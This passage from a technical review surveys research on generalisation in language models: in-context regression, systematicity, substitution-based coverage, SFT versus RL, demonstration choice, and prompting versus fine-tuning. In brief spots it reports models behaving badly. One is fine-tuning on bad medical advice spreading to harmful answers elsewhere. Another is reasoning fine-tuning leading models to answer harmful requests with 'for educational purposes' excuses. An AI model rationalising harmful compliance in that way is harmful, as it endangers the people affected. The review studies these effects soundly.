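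This is surprising because the network could have achieved a lower training error by treating its training tasks as the only possible ones. It learned to solve new tasks by falling short of the best solution to its training problem. Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian, but ridge regression is Bayesian, with a prior that covers every linear function. A prior probability of zero would still rule a task out. The experiment shows that a network's effective prior can be much broader than the tasks in its training data.

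The threshold depends on the network and the task. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 65,000 in 32. For a smaller, four-layer network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because that network could memorise fewer tasks. Below the threshold, adding training data without adding tasks made the networks worse at new tasks.

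### Training on only part of the range

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same source as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, tested what happens when training leaves out a whole region. Each of their training functions corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. These directions all lie within a certain angle of a fixed one, so they form a cap on a sphere. The researchers widened the cap in steps of 15 degrees, up to the full sphere at 180, and tested each network on functions from narrow bands at different distances from the cap's centre.

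The networks did worse on functions outside the cap only when the cap was narrower than about 120 degrees. With wider caps, they did about equally well on every function, including those outside the cap. When the answers contained noise, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

A cap of 120 degrees is larger than it may sound. In ten dimensions, most directions lie nearly at right angles to any given one, so the share of the sphere inside the cap grows very quickly around 90 degrees:

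| Angle of the cap | Share of all directions inside it | Distance from the cap to the farthest missing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 135° |
| 90° | 50% | 90° |
| 120° | 94% | 60° |
| 135° | 99.3% | 45° |

The networks therefore generalised fully only when training covered nearly all directions. But the share covered can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the change still came at about 120 degrees, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere. Symmetry doesn't fully explain it either. Once the cap reaches 90 degrees, every missing function is the negative of one inside the cap, so a network could solve it by reversing the signs of the answers, but the networks needed a wider cap.

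Goddard and colleagues also compared the networks with a Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the cap. For a function outside the cap, this estimator can at best choose the nearest direction inside it. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than the estimator on functions almost opposite the cap's centre. So the networks weren't confined to the tasks in their training distribution, even before they generalised fully.

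Narrow training also had an advantage. Ordinary least squares, the usual general method, can't determine a function in ten dimensions from fewer than ten noise-free examples. On short prompts, networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees did better than least squares when the function came from inside their cap, because their training had already narrowed down the possible answers.

To separate the breadth of the tasks from their number, the researchers trained 480 networks on caps of different widths with between 4 and 2,048 functions. The results fell into three regimes:

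| Regime | New functions inside the cap | Functions far outside it | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | poor | poor | too few functions |
| Specialisation | good | poor | enough functions, but a narrow cap |
| General solution | good | good | many functions and a wide cap |

The boundaries depend on both the number of training functions and the width of the cap they are drawn from. Enough functions to fill a narrow cap densely may be too few for a wide one, and networks trained on a few widely spread functions did badly even on new functions between them.

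Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers changed at about the same angle. A similar change occurred at about 135 degrees in a classification task and at about 60 or 135 degrees with nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers generated the functions. But the change doesn't occur for every kind of new task. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed on functions at right angles to all of those in training. A wide cap contains functions that depend on every part of the input, so a network trained on it has to use every part. If the training functions don't depend on some parts, the network can learn to ignore those parts, as the attention head studied by Collins and colleagues did.

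### Repeating a word nine times

Similar experiments with small artificial languages have revived a dispute from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why thought is systematic. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that builds both sentences from the same symbols can handle both by default, but a network could in principle handle only one.

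In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have answered this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small languages in which invented words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. Each prompt gave examples from one language and then a query:

```
dax = red
fep = blue
kiki = green
dax blicket = red red red
fep blicket = blue blue blue
kiki blicket = ?
```

The answer is three green discs. The network finds it through in-context learning, which it was trained specifically to do. Lake and Baroni reported that their best version was perfectly systematic.

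Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that version on rules slightly outside its training, where every operation had produced between 2 and 8 discs. The network couldn't learn from examples that a new word meant producing a disc nine times. It also couldn't learn a word that meant producing a disc just once, so the length of the output isn't the only difficulty. With these rules, it failed even when the query and its answer were among the examples and it only had to copy. They also trained a new network without any operations that produce four discs. It couldn't reliably learn to produce a disc four times, although its training had included both shorter and longer outputs.

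The published network also made mistakes on familiar rules. Of 100 randomly generated queries, it answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none. It answered one query that combined three familiar operations correctly for 46% of the assignments. The examples for that query showed one colour only on its own, and the network succeeded 62% of the time when that colour was green but 16% when it was yellow, though the colours play identical roles in the task.

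Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples after Lake suggested it in correspondence. This raised accuracy on the query from 46% to 64%, and on yellow from 16% to 41%. Some of the remaining errors fit another possible reading of the query, and counting those answers as correct would bring the total to 86%. The improvement shows that the fixed order caused part of the problem, but a systematic learner shouldn't depend on the order.

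The dispute is partly about what would count as an answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic, and that a network trained to behave systematically doesn't provide one even if it succeeds. A defender could reply that the network only needs to be as systematic as people, who also make mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the new queries, but they expect that people who had learned to repeat something three and five times would have no trouble with four.

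These results are strong evidence that this network is not perfectly systematic, but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general. The training included only seven output lengths, and a similarly small variety of tasks also led to specialised solutions in the regression experiments. The small variety of lengths is not a complete explanation, however, because a network trained on all seven lengths equally often did badly overall.

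### From small networks to large language models

Because the researchers in these experiments know exactly which tasks training included, they can tell a new task from a remembered one. In the regression experiments, they can also compare the network with the best possible method. The experiments show that training a network to predict what comes next doesn't necessarily confine it to the tasks it has seen. They also show that variety in the tasks can cause the change, because the researchers varied the tasks while keeping the network the same.

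Estimated thresholds such as 16,000 tasks or 120 degrees don't show whether a language model's pretraining was varied enough. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. For linear functions, the angle between two directions measures how similar the tasks are, but there is no agreed measure of similarity between, say, translating a sentence and correcting its grammar.

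A failure in a small network is also poor evidence that a large model will fail. The four-layer transformer of Xie and colleagues had met five concepts, and Lake and Baroni's network had met one family of languages. A large model's pretraining text contains counting, copying and explicit definitions of new words, so a rule like "repeat nine times" is hardly foreign to it. Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee success, though. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake and Baroni found that GPT-4 solved only 58% of their colour-language problems in 2023. (Later tests of large models on invented rules come further on.)

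It is also hard to tell when a large model's prior for a task is zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by separating meaning from syntax and combining the two in new ways. If so, a task that never appeared in full during pretraining could still have a prior above zero because its parts did appear.

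## Which inputs a set of examples covers

A learner that knows nothing about a task except its examples can still answer some new inputs. If two parts of an input have always had the same effect in the examples, the learner can swap one for the other. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define which new inputs a set of examples covers. The definition depends only on the examples, so anyone can work out the covered inputs before training a model.

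### Swapping parts that behave alike

Imagine a machine with two dials and a button. The dials put the machine into a hidden state, and the state and the button together determine the colour of a light. The learner sees only the settings and the light:

```
dials a p, button 1 -> red
dials b q, button 1 -> red
dials a p, button 2 -> green
dials c r, button 3 -> blue
```

The examples cover the unseen input "b q, button 2". The settings a p and b q gave the same light with button 1, so a learner can treat them as interchangeable and answer green.

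The unseen input "c r, button 2" is not covered. The learner has seen c r only with button 3, and has seen no other setting with that button, so it can't tell which setting c r behaves like. Setting c r may produce the same hidden state as a p, which would make green the right answer, but the examples don't show this. A fifth example, in which c r with button 1 gives red, would let the learner fill in all nine combinations of these three dial settings and three buttons.

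Chang and colleagues define coverage for inputs of a fixed length. Let $D$ be the set of inputs in the examples and $I$ some of the positions in an input, such as the two dials. Two fragments $u$ and $v$ that fit those positions are functionally $k$-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

1. $D$ contains at least $k$ pairs of inputs that are identical outside $I$, with $u$ at $I$ in one input and $v$ in the other.
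2. In every such pair, the two inputs have the same output.

The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if replacing a fragment of one with a $k$-equivalent fragment produces the other. The $k$-coverage of $D$ is the set of inputs that a path connects to a member of $D$.

In the example, a p and b q share one button, so they are equivalent for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. One shared button is weak evidence that they lead to the same hidden state, because two different states might both give red with button 1 but different colours with button 2. If the machine had 50 equally likely colours, two different states would agree on a given button one time in 50, and on two given buttons one time in 2,500.

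### Accuracy inside and outside coverage

Chang and colleagues trained small networks on a task with the same structure as the machine, $t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$. Each $x$ is one of 50 tokens, and both functions are random tables, so the only way to predict an unseen answer is to identify which fragments behave alike. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table. About 61,000 inputs use only the remaining entries, and they trained a 96-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on 10,000 of these inputs.

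Some test inputs were new combinations of table entries used in training. With only 5,000 training examples, all of these inputs were within 1-coverage, so a learner that needed just one shared context would have answered every one correctly. The actual model needed more evidence. With 10,000 examples, it was more accurate on inputs that stayed covered at higher values of $k$, and it improved late on inputs with little support, even though training went through the data up to 50,000 times. In real text, some combinations are rare, so a query can have weak support even if each of its parts is familiar.

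Other test inputs needed at least one table entry that training had never used. Accuracy on these stayed at about 2%, the rate for guessing among 50 tokens. No learner could have done better, because the missing entries are random. The differences in accuracy among covered inputs are therefore more informative than this failure.

The model's internal representations of fragments that lead to the same hidden value also became similar, and more so when the training data contained more evidence that the fragments were interchangeable. Replacing a representation with one from a run with a different hidden value moved the model's answer towards the answer for that value, so the model was using these representations.

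### How many examples full coverage takes

For a task with $n$ tokens, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner limited to $k$-coverage can answer every new combination of familiar steps once it has about $N = n^c$ random examples, where

$$c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

This ignores logarithmic factors. For $k$ of 2 or more, they also constructed tasks on which substantially fewer examples are not enough.

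A rough count gives the same exponent. There are $n^3$ possible inputs, so the training set includes any particular one with a probability of about $N/n^3$. Two dial settings both occur with a given button with probability $(N/n^3)^2$, so over $n$ buttons they share about $N^2/n^5$. While this number is small, the chance that they share at least $k$ buttons is roughly its $k$-th power. About $n$ dial settings lead to each hidden state, and linking them all requires each to have at least one partner, so

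$$n\left(\frac{N^2}{n^5}\right)^k \gtrsim 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \gtrsim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for $k = 1$ and 2.25 for $k = 2$, and it approaches 2.5 as $k$ grows. To compare this with real training, the researchers looked for the smallest training set with which a model reached 99% accuracy on new combinations soon after learning its training data. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the examples needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

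The exponent stayed about the same for GPT-2 models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It was also within the predicted range for a Mamba model, which doesn't use attention. The experiment shows that size alone doesn't replace evidence about which parts are interchangeable. But all of these models started from random weights and learned random tables, and a pretrained model may already have much of that evidence for a natural task.

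### When one variable acts along two paths

Suppose the second dial affects the light directly as well as through the hidden state. The settings a p and b q may still produce the same state, but they are no longer interchangeable, because p and q can change the light in different ways. A learner can safely swap two settings only if the second dial is in the same position in both, so it can infer the outputs of far fewer other inputs from each example.

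Chang and colleagues found that this structure was much harder for models to learn. On the original task with 50 tokens, accuracy on new combinations jumped to nearly perfect at about 20,000 training examples. With the extra path, the model still fell short of that accuracy at 50,000 examples, most of the 61,000 available. Increasing the model's size to 1.5 billion parameters made little difference. A model trained for 36,000 passes through the data reached 96%, but it had learned a separate representation of each hidden state for each value of the second token.

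Models trained to write out the hidden value before the answer, a simple chain of thought, needed much less data for tasks with several steps. For a three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the examples needed by about 3.4 instead of 6. The exponents for two, three and five steps became nearly equal, probably because the model could learn each step separately.

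Writing out the hidden value also helped with the extra path, but accuracy still wasn't perfect with training that was sufficient for the ordinary two-step task. The model's representation of the hidden value still depended partly on the second token. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models have had trouble with planning problems, where a single fact can affect the outcome in several ways, but they didn't test this.

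### Answering inputs outside coverage

Coverage limits a learner only if it relies on substitution alone. In the invented language from the beginning of this report, the query "big many wug" is not covered, because "wug" occurs in no demonstration and no chain of swaps leads to it. Qwen3-8B usually answers such queries correctly, so it must be using something besides substitution, such as the knowledge that endings don't depend on which noun comes before them.

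Chang and colleagues describe two ways a model can handle inputs that its examples don't cover. It can use a general property of a function, for example that the order of the function's inputs doesn't matter or that one of them has no effect. It can also reuse an operation learned at one step of a problem when the same operation occurs at another step. The random tables in their experiments rule out both, but natural tasks often allow them.

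A set of examples covers the same inputs in a prompt as in fine-tuning data, but a model may generalize further beyond those inputs in one case than in the other. Chang and colleagues attribute models' failure to reverse a learned relation, such as that between parent and child, to reliance on substitution. Yet Lampinen and colleagues found that a model failed to name celebrities from their descriptions after fine-tuning but named nearly all of them when the same data was in its prompt.

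### Coverage of operations

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the data are new but the task stays the same. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) instead test a model on operations, which they call modules, arranged in sequences it hasn't seen. For example, a model might learn to filter a word's letters and then sort them, then be tested on sorting them first and filtering second.

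Their measure of module coverage compares where each operation occurs in training and in the test. For sequences of $m$ operations, the shift by position is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j = i)}$$

where $P(T_j = i)$ is the share of sequences with operation $i$ in position $j$. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose that sorting comes first in 90% of test sequences and filtering in the other 10%. If each comes first half the time in training, the divergence for that position is 0.37. If sorting comes first in only 10% of training sequences, it is 1.76, and if sorting never comes first, it is infinite. A second measure does the same for pairs of neighbouring operations.

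Module coverage gives one number for a whole training set and test set, and ignores the answers. Chang and colleagues' $k$-coverage instead uses the answers in the examples to determine whether each individual input is covered.

Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers on 100,000 examples. Direct models gave only the final output, and step-by-step models also wrote the output of each operation. For both, accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the shift by position grew. But good module coverage wasn't enough for the direct models. When the operations were random one-to-one tables and the researchers split the sequences at random, direct models scored 0% on new sequences of two to six operations, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

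Direct models did much better when a new sequence computed the same function as one from training. For example, sorting a word's letters and then moving each one forward in the alphabet gives the same result as moving the letters first and then sorting them, as long as the word has no z. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent. To check how far this explained the direct models' success, they counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least a set share of inputs.

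| Share of inputs that must match | Accuracy when no test sequence has an equivalent in training | Accuracy when every test sequence has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The results are consistent with direct models mostly reusing functions they already know. These models seem to generalise well without equivalents under the strict 95% rule, but that rule leaves many near-equivalents in the training data. A model that reuses a single known function can be right only where that function matches the correct one, which is on fewer than 95% of inputs in the bottom row and fewer than 50% in the row for 50%. Apart from the 4% in the top row, the accuracies without equivalents are all below these limits.

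Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with low-rank adapters to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it didn't. The effect remained when they replaced the function names with random strings. But real programs differ in many ways, so this equivalence may not be the only cause.

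### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is also called supervised fine-tuning, to distinguish it from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) claimed that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning produces rules that carry over to new cases.

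The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the new rules.

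| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did damage, especially in navigation. The benefit of reinforcement learning was more modest in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning also needed an initial round of supervised fine-tuning to make the model's answer format stable enough for the reward to work.

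Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the poor generalization attributed to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from training with a fixed prompt. If every training example has the same instruction, the model can ignore the instruction without making any errors in training. The examples also don't show what should happen when the instruction changes.

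They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples of the card game and on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one test, the Sokoban prompt gave the four moves new names, but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The models succeeded 93% and 90% of the time, so they were still solving the puzzle with the old names despite the new instruction.

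Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions in training. Each Sokoban example used four random words as the names of the moves, and the card examples gave jacks, queens and kings various values. They also tried demonstrations with a chain of thought. These are the success rates for Llama, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, new names for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
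|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 85–91 | 12 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, fixed prompt | 21–43 | 24 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 95–99 | 30 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10–28 | 2 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts taught the model to follow some new instructions. With answers alone, it could give the face cards a new value if that number was familiar, but it rarely succeeded with 11, 12 and 13, which hadn't appeared in training. Adding a chain of thought greatly improved its results with those numbers and on harder puzzles.

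These results refute the idea that supervised fine-tuning can't generalise, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak on Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of puzzles even under the training conditions. On five cards, that baseline did better than every other method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation of the gap in the training data, and proposes filtering the data to narrow it.

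In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. They started from models without instruction training and fine-tuned them on 20,480 problems with long chains of thought, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other areas and become worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that supervised fine-tuning doesn't transfer.

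Over eight passes through the training data, performance in several other areas fell, recovered and then rose above its starting level. A study that stopped during the dip would therefore underestimate the transfer to those areas. Final accuracy depended heavily on the kind of solutions the data contained.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
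|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long chains of thought | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same final solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game with long chains of thought | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The number game contains no science, so the model can't have learned science from it. It probably learned methods, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake, that helped it use knowledge from pretraining. The gain also depends on the model. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse with the same mathematical data, and mostly just wrote longer answers.

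Repeating a small set of examples worked better than seeing a larger set once. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. More varied data still helped when the number of passes was the same. Training too much, with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, lowered accuracy in most areas, including mathematics.

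Training on the long chains of thought made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67% of their responses, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6% before training.

Chu and colleagues' slogan therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. They found that models trained on bare answers with a fixed instruction ignored new instructions, and Lin and colleagues found the same. But changing the demonstrations, while keeping the same training method, removed much of the problem. Ren and colleagues studied transfer between subjects, so their results don't directly show whether a model will follow a changed rule.

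### Adding a few examples from a missing region

If a model fails because its examples leave out part of the task, a few examples of that part may be enough to correct it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake tested this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something* (2026). They trained models on 10,000 sums of two to four single digits, such as "2 - 1 + 4 + 5 = 10". The symbol 0 could appear as the last digit of an answer like 10, but never as a number on its own.

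None of the models could then solve problems with zero. The models included GPT-2-sized ones with 124 million parameters and two open models with about 1 billion, for which the researchers replaced the familiar digits and signs with new tokens. Substitution can't help here because no training example shows what zero does in a sum.

Zeng and colleagues next included between 1 and 1,024 examples containing zero among the 10,000 training examples. For a GPT-2-sized model pretrained on text without numerals or arithmetic, 64 of these examples, or 0.64% of the training data, raised accuracy above 60% on problems containing zero. With 1,024, accuracy exceeded 90%. There are more than 28,000 possible problems with a zero on the left-hand side, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers. One example can help with many other problems because it can show which expressions are interchangeable.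 If "5 + 0 - 2" and "6 - 1 - 2" both give 3, a learner has some evidence that "5 + 0" can replace "6 - 1".

A model pretrained on language needed about 49% fewer examples of zero, averaged over the amounts tested, to reach the same accuracy as a model of the same size that started from random weights. The pretraining text contained number words, so the pretrained model may have had some knowledge of quantities that it could connect to the new symbol.

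Leaving out a different digit sometimes caused less trouble. Models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. The middle digits also had more neighbours with similar internal representations. This suggests that the models were filling a gap between familiar numbers, which is easier than extending the range at either end.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had earlier found large gains from training on the missing kind of data, though with more examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model, which judges which of two responses follows an instruction better. They trained it on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, in 69 combinations. Some of the training transferred surprisingly well. For example, training on Python programming gave 84% accuracy on questions about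 American history, where guessing would give 50%.

But the model often failed when following the instruction conflicted with what people usually write. If an instruction prohibited capitals but mentioned a $100 reward for using them, the model could prefer the response in capitals. Its average accuracy across all 69 tests was 66%. When Clymer and colleagues trained on up to 650 examples like those in the test, accuracy was close to 100% in most cases. The model could therefore make most of these judgements, but the original training examples had not made clear which judgement was required.

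Examples from the missing region can also help within a prompt, as the single "dog" demonstration did in Liu's experiments.

### Choosing demonstrations for coverage

A prompt has room for only some of the available demonstrations, and the usual method is to pick those most similar to the query. This can waste space on demonstrations that all cover the same part of the query. For example, if the query is for the largest state that borders Texas, the four most similar demonstrations may all be about the largest state, so the prompt has no example of "borders".

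Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared this method with three others. One picks demonstrations at random. Another reduces the collection to 100 varied examples and then takes the most similar of those. A mixed method starts with the most similar demonstration and adds others one at a time, each time choosing the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

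$$\alpha\, s(x, q) + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \text{average similarity of } x \text{ to those already chosen}\right)$$

where $s(x,q)$ is its similarity to the query and $\alpha$ is one half. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.88 to the query and 0.95 to the demonstration already in the prompt, while another has similarities of 0.70 and 0.40. The first scores about 0.47 and the second 0.65, so the method passes over the near-duplicate.

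The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations. For the arithmetic problems, the researchers used the instruction-trained version.

| Task | Random | Most similar | Most similar of 100 varied examples | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
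| Database queries about geography (GeoQuery) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |

The best way to choose demonstrations depends on what they need to provide. For database queries, they need to show the right components, and mixing similarity with variety gained more than eight points over similarity alone. Four demonstrations chosen this way were nearly as good as the eight most similar ones, which gave 72.0%. Variety without enough similarity was much worse, presumably because many of the demonstrations were then unrelated to the query. For film reviews, choosing by similarity worked best.

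Xiao and colleagues conclude that variety helps with harder tasks, including mathematics. The evidence is uneven, since the four methods score within about half a point of one another on the math benchmark GSM8K. In reading comprehension, random demonstrations did better than similar ones, but the mixed method didn't. Better coverage is unlikely to explain the advantage of random demonstrations, because random selection isn't designed to include the parts that a query needs. The researchers suggest that the model could already do the task and that varied demonstrations kept it from relying on superficial patterns.

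Variety also helped when the demonstrations and the query came from different sources. Similarity alone worked best when both were film reviews, but the mixed method outperformed it when the demonstrations were shopping reviews and the queries were film reviews.

A varied set of demonstrations can still leave out something a query requires. *UCS* (2026) criticises earlier selection methods for not measuring how much of a task's underlying structure the chosen demonstrations reveal, and selects demonstrations by estimating what remains unseen. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that similarity doesn't account for what the model has already learned, so a demonstration very similar to the query may give it no new information.

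Demonstrations that look similar to a test scene can be among the least useful to a robot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, ranked 20 demonstrations per task by how much they helped a robot's control program succeed. For putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration that looked most similar to the test scenes ranked 19th in usefulness, and for putting ketchup in a basket it ranked 18th. One of the most useful ketchup demonstrations ranked only 17th in similarity. The rankings of single demonstrations are noisy, and these two tasks may be extreme cases, but they are a reason to measure whether a demonstration helps instead of assuming that the closest match will.

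## How far fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour more or less broadly than its trainers intended. A model that has learned which film a person directed may be unable to name the director when asked about the film. But a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. How far a change spreads seems to depend heavily on how the model represented the training data and the new input before fine-tuning.

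### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues ran several tests, including the one with fictional celebrities, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't match descriptions to names after fine-tuning. Their other tests used nonsense words, which kept the model from answering with knowledge from pretraining. They gave the model the same data either in its prompt or as fine-tuning examples, so neither version had more facts than the other. With the largest datasets, though, the prompt held only one document in eight, because very long prompts caused interference.

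| Training data | Size | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Choosing the name that fits a description | Near zero after fine-tuning, nearly perfect with the data in the prompt |
| Comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 1,000 examples | Inferring that glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
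| Pairs such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | 69 examples | Inferring that all troff are yomp | Fine-tuning above chance, prompt much better |
| Encyclopedia-style articles about 110 invented categories | 2,200 documents | Reversals, syllogisms and facts about held-out categories | Prompt better overall, but barely better on held-out categories |

Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in the invented encyclopedia, though other facts may have given the model an indirect route to the answers. If the articles say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds without reversing the first statement. The held-out categories were difficult with either method. The only fact in training about each one was its parent category, and the model had to infer everything else from that.

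The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The larger model's near-perfect score with the data in its prompt depended partly on plausible names, since the score fell substantially when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names.

Lampinen and colleagues then improved fine-tuning by prompting a language model to write out what follows from the training data, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax", and adding these statements to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set performed nearly as well as prompting on the celebrities and better than prompting in many of the encyclopedia tests. It also helped with rephrased versions of facts from training. The added statements contain no new information, but they state the missing direction explicitly, so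 the model can be trained on it directly.

Adding inferences to the training data helps only with those that someone has thought to generate. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that this method failed completely on new knowledge structures outside the training distribution. Training a model to reason before it answers worked somewhat better. The model can propose several names and recall the description of each, which only requires the direction it learned, from name to description. Placing the data in the prompt was still the strongest method on strict reversals.

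Most of these datasets contain hundreds or thousands of examples. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with very few, using an invented operation that turns, for instance, $35^x \times \sin(x)$ into $\sin(x) \times 35^x + x^{35} \times \text{meep}(x)$. With few examples, prompting generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding examples improved fine-tuning but made little difference to prompting. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of expressions as on new examples of familiar combinations, so composition wasn't the main difficulty in this experiment. But the scores measured overlap with the correct text, so a partly wrong formula could still earn credit.

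Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each example included a description of the kinds of expression involved, such as "an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function", before the answer. Putting the same words after the answer didn't help, so the benefit probably comes from what the model writes before answering, as with a chain of thought.

### Where fine-tuning learns more than the prompt

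Prompting with examples has no general advantage over fine-tuning on them. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a grammar. Each grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with others until only ordinary tokens remain. For example, one symbol becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. The researchers gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language. The models had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and no instruction training.

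One test measured the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen new string from the language a higher probability than a randomly chosen string with a single error. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. With enough fine-tuning examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt instead, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen.

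Those two sets of scores use different numbers of examples, but fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when the numbers matched, and its lead grew with the number of examples. The two methods had similar scores in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the language used. It worked worst with tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

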